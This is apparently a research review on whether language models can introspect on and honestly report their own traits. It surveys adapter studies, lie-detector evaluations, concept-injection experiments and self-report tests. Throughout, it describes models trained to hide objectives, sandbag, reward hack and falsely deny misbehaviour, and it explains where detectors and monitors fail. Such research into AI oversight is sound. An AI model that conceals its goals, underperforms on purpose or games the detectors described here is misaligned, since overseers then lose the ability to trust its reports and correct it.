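Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a model with a single hidden purpose. A *reward model* scores another model's answers during training, and it can have biases that the other model learns to exploit. Researchers trained the *reward-model sycophant* to exploit dozens of such biases and then to conceal that it was doing so. In 100 answers, the sycophant reported two of its 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that nobody had trained directly. The sycophant never reported that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, the objective behind all its other behaviours.

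The objective may be missing because the adapter had only learned to report one behaviour per model. The sycophant may also have no access to its objective, just as a person can have a set of habits without noticing what they have in common. Suppression is also plausible because, according to Anthropic's account of how researchers built this version, the last stage of training taught it to resist attempts to reveal its hidden objective. A model trained this way might well list its habits and leave out their purpose.

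Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to the sycophant and to the ordinary Llama. The sycophant correctly said that it had a hidden objective, but Llama said the same about itself. When asked whether they aimed to do whatever reward models rate highly, Llama falsely said yes and the sycophant falsely said no. This difference suggests that training had changed how the sycophant answers, but it doesn't show whether the sycophant could have answered correctly.

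Sandbagging is a harder test. In a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained models to sandbag and another tried ten detection methods, none of which worked reliably. Shenoy and colleagues tested two of these models using an adapter whose training had included 28 models that answer certain questions correctly only when given a password. With the adapter attached, the two models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which don't sandbag.

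The difference of about 17 points would estimate a·w if the two groups were otherwise alike, but they may not be. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the two sandbaggers may share incidental features with the sandbaggers used to train the adapter, such as the training method or the style of their answers. They also had no harmless Llama models as a control. Another reason for caution is that the models typically said they would get questions on some topic wrong unless the user included a password, which described the adapter's training examples better than it described the models.

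Llama 3.3 70B also seems prone to false confessions of sandbagging. Without any adapter, it wrongly answered yes to 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging that Cooney and colleagues asked. The people who built the two sandbagging models say the models probably don't think of themselves as sandbagging. If so, the adapter may have picked up a trace of the training that made them do badly, without drawing on any self-knowledge.

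### Whether the adapter overcomes reluctance or supplies access

Shenoy and colleagues believe the adapter brings out an ability the models already have. Their best evidence is that very small adapters work. On Qwen3 14B, adding one fixed pattern of activity at a single layer made correct descriptions 2.38 times as frequent. The pattern was the same for every model, so it can't have contained the information about which trait each one had.

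But a latent ability is compatible with either explanation of why the models didn't report the trait earlier. The adapter may make them more willing to report it, or it may give them access to information that they couldn't use in their answers before.

The adapter's own training set suggests that the adapter improves models' access to knowledge about themselves, rather than only stopping them from denying it. Those models had not been trained to deny anything, yet without the adapter, Qwen models of every size tested correctly described their behaviour less than 10% of the time. With it, the rate on behaviours held out from training was 37.7% for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest. Ordinary assistant training may have taught the models to deny having quirks, and a fixed pattern might lift that denial, but the habit would have to be very strong to explain an increase this large.

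Shenoy and colleagues also looked inside a model trained to attach safety warnings to every sentence. Words related to its quirk, such as those for protective gear, were detectable partway through the network but faded before the output. With the adapter, they stayed detectable through to the output. The model seems to have information about its quirk that doesn't reach its answer, although these words might also be active because it is about to write a warning.

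Boëlle and colleagues found that, after KTO, the adapter barely improved on having no adapter for the document-trained Qwen3 14B models. The improvements they report imply that ordinary adapters produced correct descriptions about 8% of the time for these models and 17% for the conversation-trained ones. They suspect that the document-trained KTO models differ too much from the models used to train the adapter. Assuming that the Qwen versions resemble the Llama ones, the adapter's poor performance here is hard to explain if it mainly overcomes trained silence, because the document-trained models seem to have kept their descriptions and should have benefited most.

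The adapter may also work as an outside tool for reading parameters, even though it runs inside the model it reads. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the aim of such training as answering questions about how a difference in parameters changes behaviour. Boëlle and colleagues likewise treat the fine-tuned model's parameters as the adapter's input. They found that an ordinary adapter memorised its training models within about 300 steps, and that its descriptions got worse when models had learned the same tasks with different training settings.

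To address this, the researchers created extra training models by averaging the parameters of existing ones and combining their descriptions. This raised the average rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 points, to roughly 20%. The same method is commonly used to make image classifiers less dependent on their training pictures, and it may have worked here because the adapter was similarly dependent on the parameters it was trained on.

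Another experiment tests more directly whether the adapter reads only differences from the base model. Shenoy and colleagues chose two AuditBench traits, praising Anthropic researchers and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. Neither of the AuditBench models with these traits had admitted its trait without an adapter. When the researchers trained the adapter on ordinary Llama models and attached it to models that had acquired the trait separately, those models described the trait 22% and 26% of the time. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the researchers instead used each AuditBench model as the base, so that every model used to train the adapter already had the trait.

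A tool that could only read differences should have found nothing, because the trait was no longer a difference. A model with a general ability to report its traits should have done about as well as before. The result fell between the two, but it is less informative than it looks. In the second version, every training model had the AuditBench trait while the correct answer always described some other behaviour, so the training rewarded the adapter for ignoring that trait. Some of the remaining 8% to 10% may also be invented. The researchers compare these rates with 0% for models without the adapter, but the relevant comparison is with models that have the adapter and lack the trait.

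Researchers could test the outside-tool explanation by training a separate language model to read the same parameter changes, as a recent method mentioned by Boëlle and colleagues, LoRAcles, does. If the separate reader described traits just as accurately, the model would have no advantage in describing its own traits, and an overseer could use either tool. But if the adapter supplies access, or reads parameters as an outsider would, it gives no reason to think that the model was lying before the researchers attached it. For most of the conversation-trained models, one of these explanations seems better than lying.

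### Checking that a false denial is a lie

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, ran into the same problem while testing lie detectors. They count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false in the context where it makes the statement. If a detector finds no lie in a model trained to say false things, the detector may have failed, or the model may not have believed the statements were false.

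Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model has a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can only verify beliefs they can find evidence for, so their test models will tend to be the ones whose lies are easier to catch. The evidence can come from a model's behaviour, its internal activity or the way it acquired the belief, but Cooney and colleagues don't think any of these is sufficient by itself.

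They surveyed seven families of openly available models that other researchers had used in work on lying or auditing.

| Family | What the models do | Evidence of a hidden belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Perform badly unless given a password | Builders checked behaviour only |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Perform badly unless given a password, with other habits as distractions | Builders checked behaviour only |
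| AuditBench | Have one of 14 traits and resist confessing | Builders checked behaviour only |
| Taboo | Give hints about a secret word without saying it | Could be a learned pattern |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follow a coded instruction and deny being able to decode it | Could be a learned pattern |
| Soft-Trigger | Perform badly when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase | Could be a learned pattern |
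| Gender Secret | Assume the user's gender and deny knowing it | Strongest of the seven, but unstable |

Behaviour alone isn't enough to show concealment. A password-locked model may have learned to give wrong answers when there is no password, without representing the answers as wrong or itself as holding back. The verdict on AuditBench follows from Cooney and colleagues' requirement that the belief be present when the model makes its denial. The confessions that Sheshadri and colleagues cite as evidence of awareness came from the models before their final training.

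To get better test models, the researchers trained 13 from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which both write out their reasoning before they answer. Some of the new models have one of four AuditBench traits, some believe the user is male, some believe the user is female, and some deliberately make mistakes on mathematics questions in English. For each kind, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to acknowledge it in its reasoning but deny it in its answer. They collected replies to about 2,000 questions per kind, discarded those whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, had another model make small corrections, and fine-tuned on the remaining replies without the system prompt. A trained model might then reason that it knows the user is female and should deny it, and tell the user that it has no information about their gender.

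This reasoning is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models learned to write it in training, and the reflex may have spread from the answer to the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested some of the models in new situations where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. In one, the user wanted a sentence about their own day translated into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 models acted on the gender they were trained to assume in 60% of such cases, and the Qwen 3.6 models in 78%. An earlier Gender Secret model, trained to treat users as female, assumed they were male 23% of the time. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles.

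The researchers report these tests only for the gender and mathematics models. For the seven models with AuditBench traits, the evidence of belief is the reasoning that they selected and trained. The gender models hide a belief about the user, not about their own disposition. The mathematics models are therefore the best examples here of a disposition that a model can represent and still deny.

Cooney and colleagues then tested four lie detectors, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, the three detectors that don't read the written reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the 13 trained models, their scores fell to 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65. A judge model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected training examples whose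 reasoning revealed the belief, which made the lies much easier for it to detect.

Low scores on the older models could have meant that there were no lies to detect. That explanation is weaker here, at least for the gender and mathematics models. The detector that scored 0.65 asks the model whether it lied and reads its internal activity as it answers. It scored 0.85 on an ordinary Qwen 3.5 model given the secret about the user's gender in a prompt, so Cooney and colleagues attribute its lower score on the trained gender models to the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have changed how the network represents a lie, or made the denial so automatic that the network hardly represents it as a lie.

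## Evidence from inside the network

Different processing can produce the same false denial in two models, so researchers have looked for the cause inside the network. *Activations* are the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a text, and a probe searches them for one piece of information. The last layer's activations are converted into *output probabilities*, one for each word that could come next. The visible answer is drawn at random according to these probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.2% when the true answer is no and 0.3% when it is yes, the model will almost always say no, even though its output probabilities depend on the true answer.

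Measurements like these can show that a network contains some information, and altering the activations can show whether the model's answer depends on it, but neither method directly measures a motive.

### Access that appears late in training

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau repeated the experiment with randomly drawn tastes on the open Qwen3 models. They trained each model to choose between goods such as hotels and washing machines on behalf of 100 characters, but never to report a taste. Early in training, the choices of the 32-billion-parameter model already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights behind its choices at only 0.25. After about three times as much training, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83.

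Nothing in the extra training gave the model a reason to be franker about washing machines, so the training seems to have given it access to preferences that it could previously only act on. A model that has recently learned a bad behaviour might therefore deny it in good faith, then report it correctly after more training on the same behaviour. Size also matters, since all the Qwen3 models learned to choose well but only the largest learned to describe its choices.

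The training had changed only an adapter, with parts at every layer of the network. The researchers switched these parts off in sequence to estimate which layers held the tastes. The estimate was five or six layers earlier for the version that reported accurately. They suspect that the processes that put a taste into words can use it only if an early enough layer has computed it.

To test this, the researchers took a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, which couldn't describe its tastes after ordinary training. When they let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model described its tastes much more accurately and still chose well. When they froze the early layers instead, its reports were unrelated to its tastes or tended to contradict them. This is better evidence than the comparison of early and late versions, because the researchers controlled where the model could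 store its tastes. Two models could behave alike and be equally willing to talk, but differ in what they can report because training stored the trait in different places.

The results for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models show the risk of inferring motives from errors. Their reports correlated negatively with their tastes, so they tended to claim the opposite of what they preferred. These models had nothing to hide, though a person who did worse than chance on a true-or-false quiz would seem to be hiding answers they knew. Atkinson and colleagues can only speculate about the cause of the negative correlation.

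### Using the same parts to choose and to report

The researchers then asked whether they could recognise an accurate reporter without reading its reports. They made 32 pairs of models. Both members of a pair learned the same character's tastes from the same data and chose accurately, but one started from the early version and reported badly, while the other started from the late version and reported well. For each component of the newly trained adapter, they estimated how much it contributed to the choices and how much to the reports. If c and r are the two lists of contributions, the *attribution similarity* is

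(c · r) / (|c| |r|),

which is 1 if both tasks rely on the same components in the same proportions and 0 if the two lists are unrelated.

The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. Layer 38 mattered most for reports in both groups and for the accurate reporters' choices, but layer 49 mattered most for the inaccurate reporters' choices. Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour this restored. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to restore the same share.

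The measure separates groups better than individuals. The two groups' scores overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues say that a low score is not strong evidence of an inaccurate report. Within a single model, similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.20 across the 100 characters. Google's Gemma 4 31B didn't show the late improvement. Its reports improved along with its choices in some training runs and stayed poor in others.

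Nobody has yet applied the measure to a model that conceals something. A model that draws on its trait in order to deny it might use the same components to act and to answer. Its report would then be false but the similarity high, a combination that missing access should rarely produce. But a model could also deny the trait reflexively, without drawing on it, and the resulting low similarity would look the same as missing access.

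### A signal that fades before the answer

In a second line of work, researchers alter a model's activations and test whether the model notices. Jack Lindsey introduced the method, *concept injection*, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded the activity that a word such as "bread" produces, added that pattern to the network during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect an injected thought.

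In the other 80%, the model may have been unable to detect the injected thought or unwilling to report it. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions trained not to refuse requests did better, which points to unwillingness. But some of those versions also often reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for cases where a model detects an injected concept but doesn't report it in its answer. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a smaller open model, only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the injection and asked about it in the second exchange. The text was identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from activity that the network had stored while reading. They measured the probability of "yes" directly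 instead of relying on the model's stated answer.

When the prompt contained only the question, that probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a language model could have access to its earlier internal states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

They also applied the network's last step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to earlier layers. This technique, the *logit lens*, shows roughly what the network would answer if it stopped there. A difference between the two conditions emerged around layer 48 of 64. The probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% between layers 58 and 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

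Several controls support part of the interpretation that the network detected the injection but something suppressed its report at the last moment. Random patterns of the same strength raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. Answers to plain factual questions barely changed. When the researchers asked which of nine concepts they had injected, the late layers carried 0.61 bits of information about the right answer without the document and 1.05 bits with it. Identifying the concept every time would require 3.17 bits.

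But the injection also shifted answers by up to 25.8 points on questions the model found confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have also objected that reading out a concept shows only that the injected pattern is still there, not that the network has recognised it as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this objection.

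The document's effect also differed between models. The table shows accuracy at telling injected conversations from ordinary ones, where guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Question alone | Question with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama did worse with the document mainly because it began to report injections in 97% of the conversations that had none. The document seems to have led the Qwen models to report information they already had, but it made Llama guess yes more often. Anyone who tested Llama only on injected conversations would have mistaken this for candour.

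Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three causes for the fading signal but test none. Training on human feedback may have penalised claims to unusual abilities. The text used in initial training may contain few examples of AI systems that can introspect, which would make "no" the more likely continuation. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no". Only the first is trained suppression, and none of the three requires the model to have a goal.

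The wording results don't suggest strategic concealment either. Qwen2.5-Coder was 68% accurate when asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient, with no mention of injected thoughts. Adding a page of meaningless filler text raised its accuracy to 84%, more than any informative document did. There is no obvious reason why filler would make a model stop concealing what it knows. This question is also easier to answer without noticing any injection, because the concept itself may be prominent.

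One of their smaller experiments comes closer to a sensitive trait. They took the difference in activity between the ordinary model and a version with emergent misalignment, and injected it. On average, "yes" rose by 2.0 points on questions about the injection and by 16.6 points on unrelated questions without a clear answer, so they don't count this as detection. One condition showed a large rise specific to the injection, but otherwise the experiment gives little sign of a hidden awareness of misalignment that a better question could bring out.

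### Removing the default "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, went further and changed the mechanism behind the denial. In Gemma 3 27B, they found features, or patterns of activity with an identifiable role, that push the answer towards "no" by default. An injected concept activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which can switch off this default. If they don't switch it off enough, the model says no even though the injection has left traces throughout its later layers.

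They also removed the *refusal direction*, a pattern of activity that makes the model refuse harmful requests, because training a model to refuse may also teach it to deny having thoughts. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false claims of detection rose from 0% to 7.3%. Subtracting the false claims, as in the earlier formula, gives a·w = 0.108 before the change and 0.565 after it. If the change didn't affect access, then before the change access was already at least 0.565 and willingness was at most about 0.19. In that case, the original model noticed most injections and denied most of those it noticed.

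The assumption may be wrong, because some of the features that signal an injection behaved differently after the change. Macar and colleagues think that removing the refusal direction may have opened routes that the original model didn't use. In that case, part of the improvement came from new access. Adding a single trained pattern at one layer produced an even larger gain, about 75 points on concepts held out from training, with no false claims. The pattern is the same whichever concept they inject, so it can't identify the concept, but it could still lower a barrier to reporting or strengthen a weak signal.

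Later training appears to have created the models' ability to detect injections as well as their reluctance to report them. Gemma's base model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In the released versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to tell the two cases apart first appeared with *preference training*, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers over the other. Going back to an earlier version to get franker answers would therefore only produce guesses.

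### Information that is present but out of reach

A probe can also make a network seem to contain more knowledge than it does. Agarwal trained probes to predict which banned ingredients the recipe model, which can hardly list its own constraints, would leave out. The best probe reached 83.8%, which is 4 points worse than asking the model what it would use and only about 6 points better than predicting from how often it omits each ingredient. Almost all of the advantage over these omission rates came from soy sauce and sugar, and the probe may have learned only which dishes normally contain them.

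Even when a model has the information, it may be unable to produce it for reasons unrelated to concealment. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six open models definitions and asked for each word 21 times. One definition described the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. Yet it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order the researchers tried, and it produced the word in all 20 attempts once they told it the word began with u. When they rejected its wrong answer and asked again without the hint, it replied that it didn't know the word.

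If the word had been the name of a bad trait, this exchange would look as if the model had lied and then admitted the truth under questioning. This kind of failure is common, though the example is unusually clean. The models failed all 21 times on 15% to 29% of the English words. Among the failures that a recognition test could classify, they recognised about 11 words for every one they didn't. Giving them the right first letter raised the success rate from 11.2% on a plain retry to 61.6%, while a wrong letter lowered it to 4.8%.

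Some of this recognition was probably inference from the definition. When the researchers replaced the right option with a plausible wrong word, the models chose the wrong word 29% to 41% of the time in English. A first letter may also help a model search for a word that fits, and Xia and colleagues can't fully separate this from recall. In either case, the model had no incentive to withhold the word "unilateralism".

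The models could also reply that the word was on the tip of their tongue. They did so about as often for words they couldn't recognise as for words they could, with an odds ratio of 1.06, where 1 means no relationship. How often a model gave this reply depended mostly on its developer. In a wider test on English words, Gemma 3 27B gave it 4 times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times. So a model's statement that it has something it can't quite retrieve is weak evidence that it does.

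Measures computed from a model's activations and output probabilities were better than its stated confidence at predicting whether it would name a word. But the failure rate of the other five models on the same word was a better predictor than any probe of the model's own activations. The probes may therefore have measured how hard the word is, which an outsider could also find out.

If a model gives an answer only after a hint, that is therefore weak evidence that it was withholding the answer. Also, none of these measurements compares cases where the model has more or less to lose.

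### Detectors as judges of motive

A lie detector would avoid this problem if lying produced a distinctive pattern of activity in the network. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares lie detection in AIs with interrogation, which works to the extent that lying makes people stressed, but people can lie without stress. Similarly, a network may have no single process that occurs whenever it lies and at no other time.

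Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports an internal difference between a model that lies and one that never learned the right answer. Nyoma trained one small GPT-2 model to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and another to give only the wrong answers. When both gave the same wrong answer, the first model's activity was more spread out, with 2.1 to 2.3 times as much falling outside the top eight patterns. Nyoma attributes this to a conflict between the wrong answer and the truth the model knows. The second model is a good control because it is equally wrong without having learned the right answers. But only the first model had a trigger in its prompt and had learned two answers to each question, and either difference could have spread out its activity. In the larger models Nyoma tested, the lies were mostly role-play or moves in a bluffing game, so the honest and dishonest answers also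 came from different prompts.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison. Their test data included models that denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely, in exactly the same words. To separate true denials from false ones, they had Claude Opus write 60 questions that a large model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about private details of real places. They put the same denial after every question and took the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets. This difference distinguished false denials from identically worded honest ones in two of four models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. Most of the patterns they derived from models playing deceptive characters responded more to a denial's wording than to its truth.

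The method detects whether the model knows the answer, so it tests access to facts. To apply it to dispositions, researchers would need one set of traits that the model certainly knows it has and another that it certainly knows nothing about. They would therefore have to determine which of its traits the model knows about before they could build the detector.

Training on a wide range of lies has not solved the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples across 12 settings. They recorded what models believed by asking a question neutrally, then put the models under pressure, for instance by having them represent a family with a scandal, and looked for answers that contradicted those beliefs. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. Because each model was its own detector, it could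 in principle use anything in its own network.

Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in the training. On other kinds, the score reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Training on one kind of false claim of inability helped with another, but detectors trained on other lies almost never caught deliberate underperformance. The detectors had apparently learned what each setting looked like.

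One possible reason is that models lack access to what caused their answers. In one setting, examples in the prompt taught the models that a star marks the right option. A model would then choose a starred wrong answer and justify it without mentioning the star, and the researchers labelled this a lie. But the process that writes the justification may have no information about the star's influence. In that case, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, the model conceals nothing, and no amount of training on the label can teach it to notice the star. Models were also better at spotting a lie when the question attributed the conversation to another AI. This fits the explanation, although the models may also have been staying in character when asked about themselves.

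The labels were uncertain, and about 25% of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed the examples with full information. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier tests of deception detectors for often confusing a lack of knowledge with active deception. A detector that learns from such labels will classify some honest ignorance as lying, so its output can't show that a model had a motive.

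A model's denial that it sabotages work would also be a new kind of lie for most detectors. At an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75, a detector would rank an honest answer as more suspicious than a lie in 25% to 30% of comparisons. Training a detector on denied dispositions would require examples in which researchers already know that the model had access to the disposition it denied. So far, only a few models, such as those whose beliefs Cooney and colleagues checked, come close to providing such examples.

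## What unmodified models say about their own bad behaviour

Deployed models have no implanted trait and no special training to deny one. Nobody knows in advance which bad habits such a model has, so researchers must measure its behaviour before judging its self-reports. Blandfort and Pawar did this for nine kinds of behaviour and twelve model entries. Six entries are small or mid-sized models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

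### Asking models how often they would misbehave

In the sycophancy test, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user insists on another option, and the researchers record how often the model gives in. The reward-hacking test is an exam that shows the points for each option and awards the most to one the model believes is wrong. Other short tests measure lying under pressure, discrimination in loan and job decisions, and accuracy.

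In the longer tests, the model works as an agent. In PropensityBench, it can finish a task with a safe tool or a forbidden one, under increasing pressure to use the forbidden one. Two other tests are set at an airline's customer-service desk. One counts how often the agent makes a booking change that company policy forbids, and the other counts how often it hands the customer to a human. The remaining test stages situations in which a model could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die.

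Each test covers several conditions. For sycophancy, the conditions are academic subjects, so a model might give in often on law and rarely on arithmetic. Blandfort and Pawar described each condition to the model and asked in how many of 100 such situations it would take the action. They correlated these estimates with the measured rates. A model that gives the same estimate for every condition scores 0, because its answers don't show where it is more likely to misbehave.

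| What the models saw | Whom the question was about | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | Capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | Capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each answering about itself | +0.35 |
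| Nothing (the average measured behaviour of the other models) | Nobody | +0.53 |

A vague description could explain the +0.04, and showing a model the exact items did improve its predictions. But even then, it predicted its own behaviour no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general.

The +0.35 for other models' answers is partly inflated, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison scores one model's answers about itself against each model's behaviour separately. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

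A model asked about AI agents in general might consider what it would do itself. Its answer would then be a self-report, and equal scores would prove little. The researchers found some sign of this in their development data. When models predicted how another named model would do on knowledge questions, their answers fitted their own accuracy (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). But answers that draw on self-knowledge should fit the model's own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour, and on the final test data the fit was barely better.

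Even when given their own track record, models predicted their behaviour no better than an outside analyst did. Blandfort and Pawar showed each model its measured rates for some conditions, and its predictions for the rest correlated with its behaviour at +0.19. When Claude Sonnet 4 read the same records as an outside analyst, its predictions correlated at +0.28.

### Where there was something to know

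A model can show self-knowledge only where its behaviour differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's reliably measured variation is its own as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share is about 0.04 for accuracy and 0.10 for reward hacking, because the models mostly struggle with, or give in to temptation on, the same subjects. Failing to show self-knowledge there means little.

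The share was much larger for PropensityBench (0.62), hand-offs to a human (0.69) and discrimination (0.76), and largest for forbidden booking changes. On these four tests, the self-reports scored between −0.11 and +0.08.

Of the behaviours tested, handing a customer off to a human is the closest to an innocuous trait. A model has little reason to hide that it would do this, yet its self-reports scored only +0.08. This suggests that models are bad at describing such tendencies even without a motive to conceal them. The evidence is thin, with only seven conditions per model, and one result may show a trace of self-knowledge. When the models could see how each case opened, they scored +0.22 when describing themselves and +0.02 when describing AI agents in general.

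On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the stronger models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. The interval includes zero, so the stronger models were not clearly better, but it is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

### Pressure towards a respectable answer

On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower on average when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. When they could see the exact test items, the difference was 9 points. For accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher than agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar call this a self-flattering bias, though they added the analysis after seeing the test results.

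A flattering answer that models give about themselves can still be true. The largest shift between their estimates for AI agents in general and for themselves was 32 points, on the reward hacking test. Their estimates for themselves were only 2 points too low on that test, while their estimates for agents in general were 31 points too high. Without it, the average shift would be about 11 points. Models also estimated their own rate of hand-offs at 27 points below their estimate for agents in general, although handing off is often the right thing to do.

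Part of the shift may come from how models interpret the question. They may answer "Would you do this?" with a statement of policy and "How many agents would?" with an estimate. In a separate check on wording, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% of those about AI agents in general.

Denial was strongest on PropensityBench, where every model put its rate of forbidden tool use at 0 in every condition. This was correct for GPT-5.5, which never used the forbidden tool in the test conditions. But the models that did use it did so about 42% of the time, judging by the size of their error. When asked about AI agents in general, they gave an average estimate of only about 7%, so most of the error remained even when they didn't have to incriminate themselves. They may have an overly favourable view of AI agents, or the topic itself may trigger a trained denial.

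The six smaller models also always denied bad behaviour when the researchers asked about other models by name. Self-protection does not obviously explain why Gemini would deny bad behaviour by Llama, so the denials look more like a habit of speaking well of any particular AI model.

Models denied their bad behaviour more when the researchers described it explicitly. In the reward-hacking test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first estimated its rate at 75%. Its estimate fell to 0% when the researchers added a full account of the test, which described the behaviour as picking the wrong answer for points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's estimate fell from 44% to 8%. The same kind of detail slightly improved self-reports about accuracy, raising the correlation by 0.07.

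Gemini's behaviour had not changed, so at least one of its two estimates was badly wrong. The drop is consistent with training that suppresses admissions when the wording makes the conduct sound dishonest. But the longer description also made clear that the high-scoring option was wrong, which the model may not have understood before. A model that did not know how often it chose that option could then move from "I would go for the points" to "I would not give a wrong answer" without hiding anything.

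Other researchers have found similar pressure in surveys, where models show *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that this bias changed GPT-4's answers to personality questionnaires by 1.20 human standard deviations. According to *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), the effect is particularly strong in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and on familiar topics such as gender and race.

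### Letting a model admit something deniably

Survey researchers have long used methods that let people admit something without exposing themselves. In a *list experiment*, one group gets a list of harmless statements and another gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I have cheated on an exam". People report only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, then about 40% of the second group have cheated, but nobody can tell which people. This works only if the extra statement doesn't affect how people answer the others.

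Blandfort and Pawar tried this with the six smaller models on sycophancy, reward hacking, forbidden booking changes and PropensityBench. They ran each list 100 times per condition, which took about half of all their calls for predictions. The average correlation between the recovered rates and behaviour was 0.00 (confidence interval −0.09 to +0.10).

In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 to count how many statements in a list they agreed with. Every list had four plainly true or false statements, such as "Dolphins are mammals". In half of the runs, it also had one of four sensitive statements, such as that torture can sometimes be justified. Claude and Gemini reported higher counts with each of the sensitive statements, but when asked directly, Claude rejected all four and Gemini accepted only the one on mass surveillance. GPT-5 agreed only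 with the mass surveillance statement under both methods.

Chupilkin also added the statement that the Sun rises in the West, to check that models don't just give higher counts for longer lists. The counts didn't change. This control is useful, but any model can immediately identify that statement as false. Adding a harmless statement that people disagree about would test whether debatable statements in general raise the count.

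The two findings are compatible. Chupilkin measured how often models agree with a statement, but had no behaviour to compare their answers with. Blandfort and Pawar measured whether admissions rise and fall with behaviour. A list that increased a model's admissions of misconduct by the same amount in every condition would still score 0 on the second measure.

In *randomised response*, each person tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't show that the person has the trait being asked about. If 60 out of 100 people say yes, about 50 did so because of the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of everyone has the trait.

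Blandfort and Pawar got a useful signal from this method for only one model, and only on sycophancy. The correlation was +0.47, after they had used other conditions to learn whether the model's answers ran in the right direction or the reverse. The signal came from how often the model escaped into the deniable answer; the model never openly stated graded rates. The denials continued even when they promised anonymity or put the question in the third person.

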